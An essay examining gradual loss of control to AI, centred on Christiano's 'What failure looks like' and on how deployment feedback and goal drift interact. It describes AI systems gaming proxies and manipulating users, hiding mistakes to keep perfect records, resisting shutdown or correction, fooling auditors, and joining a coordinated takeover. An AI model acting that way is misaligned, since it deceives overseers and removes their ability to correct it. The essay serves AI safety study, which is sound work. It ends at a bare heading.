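# Ongoing training and deployment feedback in stories of gradual loss of control to AI

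## Training after deployment, and what counts as drift

Gradual loss of control is a kind of AI catastrophe in which people hand more and more of their work to AI systems, the systems do well by the measures people have for it, and some years later people find that they can no longer steer the result. No machine seizes power on any particular day. When Filan (2021) interviewed Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person whose orders to subordinates somehow have no effect. The rich person still has all the money on paper, but doesn't know whom to talk to, cannot find out what is happening and has nobody to hold accountable.

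Christiano gave two reasons why people in that position could not simply take the work back. First, there may be no other way to do it nearly as efficiently, so opting out becomes a hard coordination problem. Second, in a world of ten billion people and a hundred billion human-level AI systems, the systems may by then control the mechanisms people would have used to delegate to someone else. On this account, the decline stays quiet only because people do not push back very hard. If they did, Christiano expected something more like an outbreak of violent conflict.

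In several well-known accounts, developers keep training the systems after deployment, using sales figures, complaints, audits and customer ratings. This training could lead to loss of control if years of bad incentives change the goals of systems that started out decent. The same outcome could also follow if the systems had the wrong goals from the start, and later training might only make them better at pursuing those goals. Developers need to detect wrong initial goals before release, but if goals can change in use, they also have to keep monitoring systems that passed every test.

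### Weights, scores and proxies

The AI systems in these accounts are mostly neural networks, or something built on them. A network contains many numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training adjusts these weights. Developers of a large language model first train it to predict text well. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The scores can come from human raters, from a second network that imitates human raters, or from an automatic check such as whether a program runs. The scores, rewards or corrections a system learns from are its feedback signal. Deployment means putting the system to real use, and feedback from that use, such as sales or user ratings, is deployment feedback.

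Scores rarely measure what people care about. A firm that wants to make useful things can count its profit, and a city that wants safe streets can count reported crimes. These measurable stand-ins are called proxies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a system to grab a ball with a claw, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball, and the judges rewarded it.

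People choose a proxy because it correlates with the target in the cases they know. Optimization searches for whatever makes the proxy high, including cases where that correlation fails, and a stronger search finds more of them. This is called Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the stage at which people have optimized a useful metric so heavily that optimizing it further achieves nothing or does harm. Even if a proxy has worked well for years, that is only weak evidence about how it will work once a more capable system is optimizing it. Deployment feedback has a further weakness, because the system may be able to influence the measurement. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that is rewarded for developing popular software and scores higher by designing addictive interfaces or biasing the user feedback.

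### Ways of learning on the job

Developers of large language models have mostly kept training separate from deployment. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from Oxford's AI governance group, AIGI, illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Developers train CodeBot, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Users then work with it for months, and their conversations don't change the model. Meanwhile, the developers collect feedback, then train, test and release a second version. The piece, published in January 2026, concluded that continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models.

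The time between versions can shrink. A company that retrains every week on fresh user data still makes separate updates that it could in principle test, but a week leaves little time for testing. The fresh data also consist of users' reactions to last week's version. Some consumer products already learn from their users' reactions. Ngo and colleagues describe feedback loops in which a model's outputs change what users believe and do, and those changes then appear in the data the model is next trained on. They think existing loops have small effects but expect the effects to grow as more capable systems train on real-world tasks.

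When there is no interval between updates, training is continuous and online. CodeBot's weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so the model in month six differs from the one in month one and from the one the testers examined. The original safety training is not protected from these changes, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else, and neural networks tend to overwrite old learning with new. A keynote abstract, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), adds that many existing techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static base model.

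A system can also learn without changing its weights, by storing notes, past conversations or documents and rereading them later. Oxford AIGI treats this as the milder case because anyone can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. *Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on groups of language-model agents that work together over long periods, however, describes behavior that departs from what users intended without any retraining. Shared memory carries each departure into the next round of work. After months of notes that build on earlier notes, finding the document to delete may be harder than deleting it.

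### When does training end?

The usual picture of training and deployment combines three differences. First, the weights change during training and stay fixed afterwards. Second, mistakes in training do little harm, because the system works in a sandbox or nobody relies on its outputs, while mistakes in deployment can do a great deal. Third, developers choose the training data, but inputs in deployment come from the world, and these may be different and may keep changing.

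The properties that usually distinguish deployment from training don't always occur together. KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, kept training while people used it. A physical robot can wreck itself while it is still learning. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to answer questions by browsing the web, had no sealed sandbox during training, and a developer can put a half-trained model to work in-house long before release. The change in data can also come before release. A system that grows more capable in the middle of training can begin to come up with plans it couldn't before, which puts it in a new situation even though nothing outside it has changed. So an argument about what happens "after deployment" has to specify which of these properties it relies on. Accounts of gradual loss of control typically describe systems whose weights are still changing and whose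 mistakes already have real consequences, a combination that the usual picture of training and deployment leaves out.

One argument against distinguishing training from deployment is that useful agents will have to learn from errors that never came up in training, whether through further weight updates or by writing things down. Harmless training followed by frozen deployment also describes academic research better than it describes products. The main argument for keeping the distinction is that a system may become generally capable before anyone gives it real work. Its goals would by then be largely settled, and the supervision it received on the job would be small compared with its earlier training. This argument rests on a forecast of how much training happens before and after deployment. Anyone who has read accounts of gradual loss of control would naturally hesitate to rely on it here,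 because those accounts give deployment feedback years to accumulate.

Ngo and colleagues assume separate training and deployment phases for simplicity, and an endnote gives three reasons for supposing that training eventually stops. First, developers commonly do stop training. Second, an analysis should describe the ways of failing before it turns to remedies, and continued training is one possible remedy. Third, a system that keeps training still meets unfamiliar situations, because the world and the system's own behavior keep changing. They cite an experiment in which an agent that was in training throughout cut down every tree before it learned to leave some standing so that the forest could regrow.

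If training never ends, "the start" has no obvious date. It could be the first adjustment of the weights, the first scored task, the first customer, or last week's update. An author who moves the date could turn almost any story of systems that went bad into a story of systems that were bad from the start. From here on, "the start" means first deployment, the first day on which a system does work whose results matter beyond its own training, whether for customers or inside the company that built it. If developers train a system further, the later version counts as the same system and keeps the same start date.

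### Where the fault can lie

Christiano uses the term intent alignment for what people want from these systems, and he told Filan it means that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do." An assistant can meet this modest standard even if it misunderstands some of its user's wishes, so long as it is trying to help. Christiano also granted that words like "trying" are shorthand and may not fit real systems very cleanly.

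Once the date of first deployment is fixed, a failure of intent alignment can arise in three ways. The system may already have goals its operators do not want when it is first deployed (initial misalignment). The feedback signal may reward something other than what people want, in the first training run and in every later one (a faulty signal). Or the system's goals may change after first deployment (drift). The definition of drift deliberately excludes changes in how well a system pursues the same goals.

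A faulty signal is a fact about the training, while initial misalignment and drift are facts about the system, so they can occur together. A faulty signal can produce either of them, or neither if the system learned good goals anyway and keeps them. A system can also go wrong when the signal is mostly sound. Ngo and colleagues describe agents in a toy environment that were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which took one key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers later supplied more keys than boxes, the agents competently went on gathering keys they could not use. Christiano's two stories from 2019 differ in a related way, since one concerns optimizing measurable quantities and the other concerns systems that seek influence.

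An older pair of terms, outer and inner alignment, covers some of this. Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, explains outer alignment as the problem of specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, and inner alignment as ensuring that a system trained on that reward tries to act on those preferences. Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls the terms "useful intuitive handles" but says they do not divide the problem cleanly enough for research. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* quotes his remark that one generally cannot look at a system and sort its parts into outer and inner. The terms also do not, by themselves, specify when a goal went wrong, which is what matters here.

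"Drift" is also used more broadly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies it to any change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. Such a change can have more than one explanation. In an example from Oxford AIGI, users often protest when CodeBot refuses a request, many of them turn out to be legitimate security professionals, and CodeBot's updates reward user satisfaction. CodeBot will come to refuse less often. It may have the same goal as before and a better estimate of who is asking, or it may now pursue user satisfaction at the expense of safety. Only the second would be drift in the narrow sense, and counting refusals would not distinguish the two. Christiano used the word even more loosely when he told Filan that the world might "gradually drift off the rails," meaning that humans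 would have less and less idea of what was going on, which could happen even if no AI system's goals changed.

Ngo considers two possibilities for systems that keep training in deployment. Feedback may change their goals easily, in which case people who notice misbehavior can quickly train it away, and a bad outcome is mainly due to the rewards they chose. If the goals are robust instead, a penalized system may learn only that people tend to catch this kind of misbehavior, and keep the goal that led to it. Ngo points out that humans learn quickly from experience but still hold on to some deep desires through a great deal of punishment. Easily changed goals also carry a risk, since bad feedback can, other things equal, easily spoil them.

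### The freezing test and the aligned-start test

Two thought experiments help to separate these possibilities. In the freezing test, we suppose that all learning stopped at first deployment and ask whether control would still be lost. In the aligned-start test, we ask the same question but suppose that the systems began with the intended goals and then received the same feedback. Neither test comes from the literature. We use them to ask the same questions about stories whose authors had different concerns and used different words.

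"All learning" includes new versions and accumulated memory as well as changes to the weights, though a frozen system can still plan with the knowledge it has. "The same feedback" means the same scoring rule. A system with different goals would act differently and so receive different scores under that rule.

Suppose a woman owns the only grocery in a small town and installs a pricing system. She wants the shop to earn her a living and keep the town's goodwill. The system learned to set prices by imitating her past ones, and from its first day in the shop, weekly updates reward it for profit. Over two years, the updates teach it to charge more before storms, and more for heavy goods that people without cars cannot fetch from elsewhere. She has lost control of her shop, on a very small scale, because by the time she objects, her rent and bank loan are both based on the higher profits, and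 she cannot return to the old prices without closing.

Suppose instead that the system stops learning on the first day. It keeps imitating her old prices, which slowly go out of date, but she can replace it whenever she likes, so she doesn't lose control. Now suppose the system starts out fully sharing her aims and still gets weekly updates. Each update strengthens whatever raised profit, and storm prices raise profit. If feedback can change the system's goals, it will care a little less about the town's goodwill each week, and she will eventually lose control. The faulty feedback signal causes this loss by making goals that were right at the start drift.

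Other versions of the shop give the other combinations of answers.

| Lost if frozen? | Lost after an aligned start? | What the story needs | The shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Later learning, whatever the start; usually this means drift | The version just told |
| Yes | No | A bad start; later learning is unnecessary | The system pursues only profit from day one and can work out storm prices unaided; the owner's goals would have survived the updates |
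| No | No | A bad start and later learning together | The system pursues only profit from day one but cannot predict demand until the updates teach it to; the owner's goals would have survived the updates |
| Yes | Yes | Neither one in particular: each is enough alone, or the cause lies outside the systems' goals | The system pursues only profit from day one, and the updates would spoil any replacement; or the bank dictates the prices regardless |

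The version with two noes is the easiest to misread. The system pursued profit throughout and gained only skill, but the story looks like a case of drift because freezing would have saved the shop. The freezing test therefore cannot establish drift by itself. A yes on the aligned-start test does not prove drift either, because an owner could also lose control to a system that still shared her aims, if it became so good at its job that she forgot how to do it. In such cases, one has to check the story for whether the systems' goals changed at all.

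The aligned-start test is also the harder of the two to apply, because it depends on how firmly a system keeps its goals under feedback that favors different ones. A writer can stipulate this in a story, but finding it out for a real system takes experiments.

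## Christiano's first 2019 story: optimizing what can be measured

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two forms an AI catastrophe could take if people do not solve intent alignment. Christiano wanted to replace the stereotyped image in which a powerful, malicious AI system takes its creators by surprise and quickly overpowers everyone else. In Part I, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and over the years they lose the ability to get anything else. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper." Part II, about systems that seek influence, ends more violently.

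Part I is short and abstract. It names no companies and gives no worked example, so identifying the role of retraining in it takes some interpretation.

### From Bob's vote to the whole economy

Suppose a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. The staff can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work, or they can build a good predictive model of him and search for actions that would lead him to vote for her. Both techniques suit any goal that is easy to measure over a short period. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because the result can't be easily measured soon afterward. Whoever helps him has to understand why a given answer would lead to good results. Data still matter, but people need to understand how to learn from them.

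Christiano also says that reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and that making someone wealthier on paper is easier to measure than giving them more control over resources. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning will widen the gap by letting them try a huge number of strategies and search an enormous space of possible actions. Companies and public agencies already favor what they can count, and machine learning adds to that pressure. Today, people steer society partly by thinking and talking about the future they want. That kind of reasoning will lose influence if it falls behind reasoning that trial and error keeps improving, even if it doesn't get any worse.

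Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why powerful AI should make this problem worse, since human organizations also chase what is easy to measure, and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that AI need not have this weakness, but replied that he was describing what was most likely to go wrong. He said that machine learning mostly means a few technologies that either "try a bunch of things and do more of what works" or consider many options and take the one they predict will work. Part I's argument therefore fails if developers learn to train systems on goals that nobody can easily measure, though Christiano thinks that in a real sense this would require solving alignment.

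In the meantime, people will use proxies, and Christiano describes how four of them stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Companies first profit by giving consumers something of value, but eventually profit mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors try to use their growing profits to change the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. Police forces reduce complaints and make citizens feel safer, but eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. New laws seem to solve constituents' problems, eventually because lawmaking has undermined people's ability to perceive problems. In the last three cases, the score depends on what people believe, so a system can score well just by changing their beliefs.

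*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke 2020) gives a milder example without AI. US police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its figures influence officers' promotion and pay. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80 percent, while officers told interviewers that the real drop was about 40 percent. So the proxy partly worked even though officers underreported crime. The tampering eventually came to light, but Clarke suspects that similar tampering by machine learning systems would be harder to catch because those systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, partly disagreed, since he thinks such systems are more interpretable than humans and that the worry therefore applies mainly if one system replaces a whole department.

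For a while, people can cope with failures like these by improving the proxy and adding ad hoc rules against manipulation and abuse. But as the systems grow more complex, fixing them becomes too hard for human reasoning, and people leave that to trial and error as well. Suppose a city learns that its automated police service has been discouraging complaints. It adds an anonymous survey, then an audit of the survey, and finally buys a second system to design the audits. The city has to score that system too, and it uses public confidence in the audits two years later. This may be a better measure than the number of complaints, but the second system can also learn to raise it without making anyone safer.

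Eventually, large-scale attempts at reform meet opposition from millions of systems pursuing simple goals. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano expects populist movements that sense a problem but are mostly misdirected, and intellectual elites who cannot tell whether the situation is good or bad, because people really are getting richer. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. The systems are also optimizing for looking prosperous, among other things, so a government would have to slow down while its own statistics looked excellent.

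### Which steps need learning after deployment?

Only some of these steps require systems to learn from real outcomes. The campaign that tries out pitches on Bob learns from outcomes, but a predictive model could do all its learning beforehand and then plan. The growing gap between measurable and unmeasurable goals could also come from training in simulation, before a system is deployed. When Christiano writes that proxies will diverge from what people care about "over time," he doesn't say why this takes time. The deployed systems might be learning from sales and complaints, developers might be releasing more capable ones, or people might be giving the same systems more to do.

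The repair stage more clearly depends on feedback from deployment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a society full of AI systems, so a process that repairs proxies by trial and error has to run its trials on the real society. Part I also ends with human reasoning losing to manipulation and deception that is "continuously improving by trial and error." That improvement has to continue after deployment because people keep changing their defenses.

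Christiano doesn't specify what does the learning. A company could retrain its pricing system every week, or replace it every year with one that another team trained from scratch. Engineers could adjust the system by hand. The system could also stay the same and win business from less ruthless rivals. Christiano says the concern in Part II applies both to gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, and to engineers tweaking an automated company. Part I can be read the same way. This broader reading matters because competition can change what the surviving systems pursue even if no individual system's goals change.

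On the most natural reading of Part I, the systems' goals do not drift. The company's systems pursue profit throughout, at first by making good products and later by capturing regulators, and they only become better at it. The problem is the feedback signal, which rewarded profit all along. A system's goals may well change when people improve a proxy and retrain the system on it, but people wanted that change.

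The process may also be quicker than it sounds. In the comments, Christiano called Part I misleading on this point because the period could be pretty brief to an onlooker. In a 2021 interview with Filan, his best guess was that AI would take one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labor basically obsolete. Weekly retraining over three years would still produce more than 150 updates, but a legislature would have little time to respond.

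### If the systems stopped learning

Part I concerns a whole economy, so it has no single day of first deployment. The freezing test here means that each system stops learning on the day it is deployed and nobody releases a successor.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, imagined systems that learn only by trial and error. One system, assigned to reduce crime rates, makes the crime report forms longer. Fewer people report crimes, but humans quickly realize what it is doing. Hobson thought people would have to patch the system many times before it found a method they wouldn't notice. If it stops learning on its first day, it never finds such a method, and the city can shorten the forms or get rid of the system.

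More generally, frozen systems would become outdated. A sales system would keep using the pitches that worked when it was released, even as customers tired of them, journalists explained them and legislators banned a few. Part I describes a race between human reasoning and reasoning honed by trial and error, and freezing the systems would stop only the latter from improving.

The answer is less clear for systems that plan from a predictive model. A frozen system with a good enough model of regulators could work out on its first day that capturing them would serve its objective, and its model might stay accurate for years. If such systems already ran most of the economy, people could lose control before their models became outdated. But people would not put newly released systems in charge of most of the economy. In Part I, they gradually give up influence to systems that keep improving, and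 it is hard to see why they would continue if the improvement stopped. So the answer to the freezing test is no for the story as Christiano tells it, and would be yes only if the systems were already extremely capable at release.

### If the systems began with the right goals

Suppose the systems start with the intended goals, but companies and governments keep scoring them on profit, complaints and reported satisfaction. A sales assistant that wants customers to buy only what is good for them will sometimes talk one out of a purchase, which lowers its score. If feedback can change its goals, the updates will gradually weaken them, as they did with the grocery's pricing system. Otherwise, the assistant will go on giving honest advice, and its owner will notice that the shop next door earns more. The owner can then replace it with the assistant that shop uses.

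Clarke worries in a footnote that Part I could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, but leaves that possibility for another time. The sales assistant example shows one way this could happen.

A good counterargument is that systems with the right goals would presumably warn people about bad measures and help them design better ones. Carl Shulman, who debated the essay with Christiano in the comments, expected people with fairly aligned AI to use it immediately to make more aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage from things like Facebook's maximization of clicks. If people had already lost the power to do so, Shulman expected the loss of control to become nearly total. On this view, the partial loss of control in Part I is unstable. Shah also somewhat expected the problem in Part I to be solved by default, since people could use increasingly capable AI to improve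 their own reasoning.

A commenter called SoerenMind saw a difficulty with Shulman's proposal. Systems that are only somewhat aligned may aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so people would need to be able to check the systems' solutions. But if people could do that, supervising AI would already be relatively easy.

The aligned-start test keeps the scoring rule fixed, so a society that takes good advice and changes its measures falls outside the test. If the measures stay the same, people still lose control, so the answer is yes. But people might not keep the same measures, because honest systems could make a strong case for better ones in their first months, before retraining and competition had changed the systems much.

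Part I therefore requires a faulty signal and continued learning from it, but not drift, because in Christiano's version the systems pursue the proxies from the beginning. Drift would be part of the story only if they started out pursuing something better than the proxies.

### Does the story get started at all?

At the end of the 2010s, grue_slinky's *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raised three objections. One draws on the history of optimization. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems. He later used it on an IBM 701 computer to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer came up with. The result included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next result included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts,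 he gave up and ate a common-sense diet. According to grue_slinky, people usually try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it fails, and stop using it there, rarely with any large-scale harm.

One reply was that early algorithms only gave recommendations, which people could ignore, whereas the systems in Part I act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. Another was that the story applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 percent, which has little historical precedent. Dantzig's program also differed from the systems in Part I because it did not learn from his reactions. If it had received a score for every menu he agreed to eat, it might well have found one that looked sensible but was bad for him.

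Another objection, from grue_slinky, was that companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by 2019 with no particular sign of Part I unfolding. A commenter answered that AI still had very little economic impact, but that concerns about fairness and bias were already evidence of Part I, since nobody can measure how fair a classifier is. Zvi, a reader of Christiano's essay, went further and asked whether Part I described the future at all, or just current events. The description is probably too vague to test, since one careful reader thought the process had not begun and another thought it was well under way.

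The remaining objection was that ease of measurement is only one of several things that could make AI progress uneven. Deep learning also needs huge datasets, and a country's GDP provides at most a few hundred data points, so AI might help microeconomics much more than macroeconomics. One could tell a story of things going wrong for each of these limitations. I think this is the weakest of the three objections, because people can usually tell when a system does its job badly for lack of data, whereas a system with a bad measure may do very well at the wrong job.

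### Five ways to get stuck

Even if proxies stop tracking what people want, people might notice later and correct the problem. Clarke spent about 70 hours on this question and described five mechanisms that could prevent them from doing so.

*Short-term incentives and collective action.* A company or government that refuses to use AI on easily measured goals will fall behind on them and lose influence to others that use it. Clarke's example is a police chief who realizes that predictive policing software is biased but can't easily drop it, because reported crime might rise, which would hurt the chief's career. Everyone might prefer a world with less of this software, but each department does better by keeping it.

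The people who profit from these systems will use some of the profit to oppose restrictions (regulatory capture). Clarke points out that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules.

Whether things are going badly will be ambiguous for a while, because people will be better off than they are today. Defenders of the situation can point to clear numbers that are all improving, while critics have only a vague sense that the world could be better. This disagreement makes collective action even harder.

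Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make our future worse. Some people would look for ways to modify the network and others would try to undermine the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. AI could become just as hard to give up. Once it does the work of most doctors and lawyers, we would probably close most medical and law schools, and then nobody would have the skills to take the work back.

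Switching off or modifying a system usually lowers its score, so the system has a reason to prevent it. What it can do to prevent this depends on how general it is. A narrow police system minimizing complaints by the end of the day might better protect people who don't complain. A more general system could divide the public's attention, undermine leading reformers, or cut funding for research on AI that can pursue hard-to-measure goals.

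Clarke uses the last two to argue that the loss of control would be permanent, and thinks the others mainly explain why people would be slow to act. Shah agreed that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in.

Clarke also looked for precedents, and Shah found one of them a surprisingly good fit. In 1769, the Māori were the only people in New Zealand. Each tribe gained by trading land for British guns and tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. By 1872, the British had great influence over the country's future. On Clarke's account, this required a change only in the best way for the British to achieve their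 aims, not in the aims themselves.

### Does permanence require power-seeking?

The New Zealand case involves a group that sought and took power. A discussion of Nanda (2021), *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, included the question of whether Part I could become permanent without anything of that kind. Neel Nanda, who had just started as an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, treated "you get what you measure" as a separate threat model from power-seeking AI, and compared the difficulty of removing bad AI systems with that of banning social media.

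A commenter objected that this only explains why AI in general might become permanent. People may come to depend on AI completely, but this does no lasting harm if they can still find and fix its problems. In the commenter's view, the right comparison is with fixing social media, which doesn't seem very hard. YouTube's recommendation algorithm started out maximizing clicks, and YouTube has already modified it to learn from human feedback.

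The commenter then went through Clarke's list, arguing that without power-seeking AI, there is no reason for collective action problems or honest disagreement to be much worse in hundreds of years than they are now. The commenter saw regulatory capture as a problem with the people who control AI, which would make intent alignment a strange focus, and argued that dependency doesn't prevent repairs. That left only opposition, which the commenter thought requires systems that seek power.

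The YouTube example is a good one because the remedy was more feedback. A company can use the same retraining to make a recommender worse or better, depending on what it rewards. But Christiano also expected repairs like this to work for a while. YouTube changed what it measured after people recognized that clicks were a poor measure, and Part I is about what happens once people can no longer recognize when a measure is poor. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a more recent essay, similarly argues that the misaligned language models developers have met so far are the easy version of the problem, because people can easily verify that they are misaligned. The commenter's argument therefore depends on people remaining able to identify problems, and Part I gives a reason to expect that they won't.

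Clarke's example of farming also partly counts against the objection. Agriculture arguably made average human life worse for thousands of years. Communities that had adopted it could not go back to hunting and gathering, because their populations had grown too large and they had probably lost some of the skills. This happened without any resistance from the crops themselves. But farming societies did displace foragers by force, and farming did not stop later generations from improving their lives. Dependency can evidently make a bad arrangement last a very long time, but it is less clear that it can make one permanent.

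Christiano largely agreed with the commenter. In a reply that another reader later quoted under the original essay, he called catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" a subset or framing of misaligned power-seeking, and considered power-seeking "the main way the problem is locked in." This departs little from the 2019 essay, which already described millions of systems opposing large-scale repairs. A system that blocks its own correction to protect its score is seeking power in the relevant sense, even if power is only a means to that end.

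If Christiano is right, Part I is a separate account of how systems come to pursue the wrong things and why people fail to notice, but it does not have its own ending. The reply also implies that stopping all learning at first deployment would still prevent most of the story, but that stopping it after the systems have become capable enough to resist correction would not, since they could resist with what they already knew.

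Christiano expects much less to go wrong without power-seeking. AI might be of little help with problems that lack quick feedback, such as improving governance. He regards this as a missed opportunity, like the failures of the education system, rather than an existential risk.

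## Christiano's second 2019 story: influence-seeking systems

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes the power-seeking that Christiano later called the main way Part I's problem gets locked in. Systems in Part I resist correction because it would lower their scores, whereas some systems in Part II want influence for themselves and score well because good scores help them get it. Part II starts in the same rich and confusing world as Part I, but Christiano described its ending as "going out with a bang."

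An influence-seeking system behaves well or badly depending on which gives it more power over what happens. Christiano's examples from outside AI are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Influence-seeking systems may be rare at first, but anything that reliably expands its influence tends to end up dominating a large system, unless competitors or a deliberate effort hold it back.

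### How training could find an influence-seeker

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and a neural network's weights encode one. Training searches through an enormous number of policies by keeping the changes to the weights that raise the score. The score depends on what a policy does, so two policies that do the same things for different reasons get the same score.

Suppose a hospital trains a system to manage its supplies. One possible policy orders gloves on time because its goal is to keep the wards stocked. Another has the goal of controlling as many budgets as it can, and also orders gloves on time because it can predict that the hospital will replace a system that lets the wards run out. The second policy needs a good understanding of hospitals and its own position, which is why Christiano expected the problem only once training produces systems with a detailed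 understanding of the world.

Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would find such policies. One reason to worry is that influence helps with almost any goal, so a wide variety of goals could lead a system to seek it, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target.

One reason for reassurance is that training gradually modifies policies that already work. Early on, the hospital's system has no concept of a budget and scheming wouldn't help it, so it can only score better by getting better at ordering gloves. By the time it could scheme, it might already be doing roughly the right thing for roughly the right reason, and later training would build on that.

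Christiano's reply was that the system will eventually become sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence, and by then it may still have an imperfect idea of the intended goal. A slight increase in influence-seeking would then raise its score as much as a slight improvement in its idea of the goal. But equal scores don't imply that training would make both changes equally often. A system that already cares about stocking the wards may need only a small correction, whereas influence-seeking might require a new motive and the planning to act on it. Christiano concluded that it was "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

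More recent work on selection has not settled which motives to expect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that training favors a pattern of thought to the extent that the actions it produces lead to it influencing the deployed system's behavior. A pattern can have this kind of influence even if it involves no desire for power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several kinds of motive that would do about equally well, so selection by score cannot distinguish between them. Some systems might seek high reward or something close to it, some might seek influence as a means to a distant goal, and some might have a jumble of motives that happens to produce high-scoring behavior.

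### Creating, spreading and hiding it

Feedback does three jobs in Part II. It can create influence-seeking, spread it, and hide it.

Feedback creates influence-seeking when scores lead training to a policy that seeks influence. In Part II, this mostly happens before deployment, and Christiano worries about influence-seeking that "emerged and survived the training process." But the search for policies can also happen through engineers' adjustments or trial and error across a whole economy, so influence-seeking could first appear after deployment.

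Influence-seeking systems spread after deployment, and their weights don't have to change for this to happen. They make themselves useful and look as harmless as possible. They earn money for their owners, make sensible policy recommendations so that more people will consult them, and try to help people feel happy. The hospital is pleased with its supply system and puts it in charge of staffing too. The relevant feedback is a renewed contract or a good reputation, and a system can still get either one after it has stopped learning.

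A comment on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025) suggests that deployment may spread bad motives more readily than it creates them. The commenter considered text memories that deployed systems keep and reuse, and expected selection among them to be less intense and more benign than selection in reinforcement learning. But selection may be much stronger on systems whose weights change during use than on text memories.

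An influence-seeking system has reason to hide its influence-seeking both before and after deployment, because developers release the systems that pass their tests, and customers and regulators keep checking them afterward. If people give more influence to systems that "seem nice and straightforward," then seeming that way becomes an influence-seeker's best strategy. Careless testing can make it even more likely that influence-seekers are chosen. For example, an honest supply system at a hospital might report that it ordered the wrong gloves, while an influence-seeker would fix the order without reporting the mistake and keep a perfect record. If the hospital promotes systems with perfect records, it will promote the influence-seeker.

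Christiano called attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems," and thought they depend on the suppressor knowing or understanding something the influence-seeker does not. If AI systems become more sophisticated than humans, the suppressors will have to be automated too. The hospital might buy a second system to audit the first, but an influence-seeking auditor would also score well in training. Christiano thought avoiding end-to-end optimization, in which developers train a whole system on its final result, might help because people would understand more of the system's reasoning. But once influence-seekers exist, a messy world of many separate systems gives them more opportunities.

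### When society can no longer recover

There may be some warnings. An automated corporation might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might start seizing resources when people detect its bad behavior and try to shut it down. Christiano expected people to understand the general problem but to have trouble judging the size of the risk. Fixing the problem might also be expensive, so they might wait for a clear warning, but if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one.

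Control is lost once society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Before that point, an influence-seeking system does best by behaving as people intend, because they could replace it if it didn't. After that point, it stops behaving well because it has more to gain from a strong position after such a failure than from the goodwill of existing institutions. This sudden betrayal is not drift, since the system's goals stay the same and only its opportunities change, though a hospital that had relied on its supply system for ten years would naturally think that the system had changed.

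Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock causes a few systems to fail, which worsens the disruption and puts other systems in situations unlike any in their training. Frightened people also make mistakes. Many of the failing systems may simply be malfunctioning, not seeking influence. Unlike an ordinary disaster, this one leaves people with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

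In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explained why so many systems might turn on humans at once. If a single system misbehaves, other systems can stop it or report it to humans. So a system has good reason to join a takeover only if it expects the others to join, much as in a human coup. The systems may all behave for years because each expects the others to. If a war then makes human control look shaky, a few systems may defect, which gives the rest a reason to follow. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer defectors it takes to start one. Christiano called these conclusions somewhat speculative and put their likelihood at "tens of percent."

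The original essay also allows for an ending without any visible catastrophe. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. They would panic and try to respond, but only through the same automated institutions. A reader who later reviewed the essay described Part II as the classic "treacherous turn," in which an AI system cooperates until it is strong enough not to, except that it happens piecemeal in many systems across society.

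### Alex in the lab

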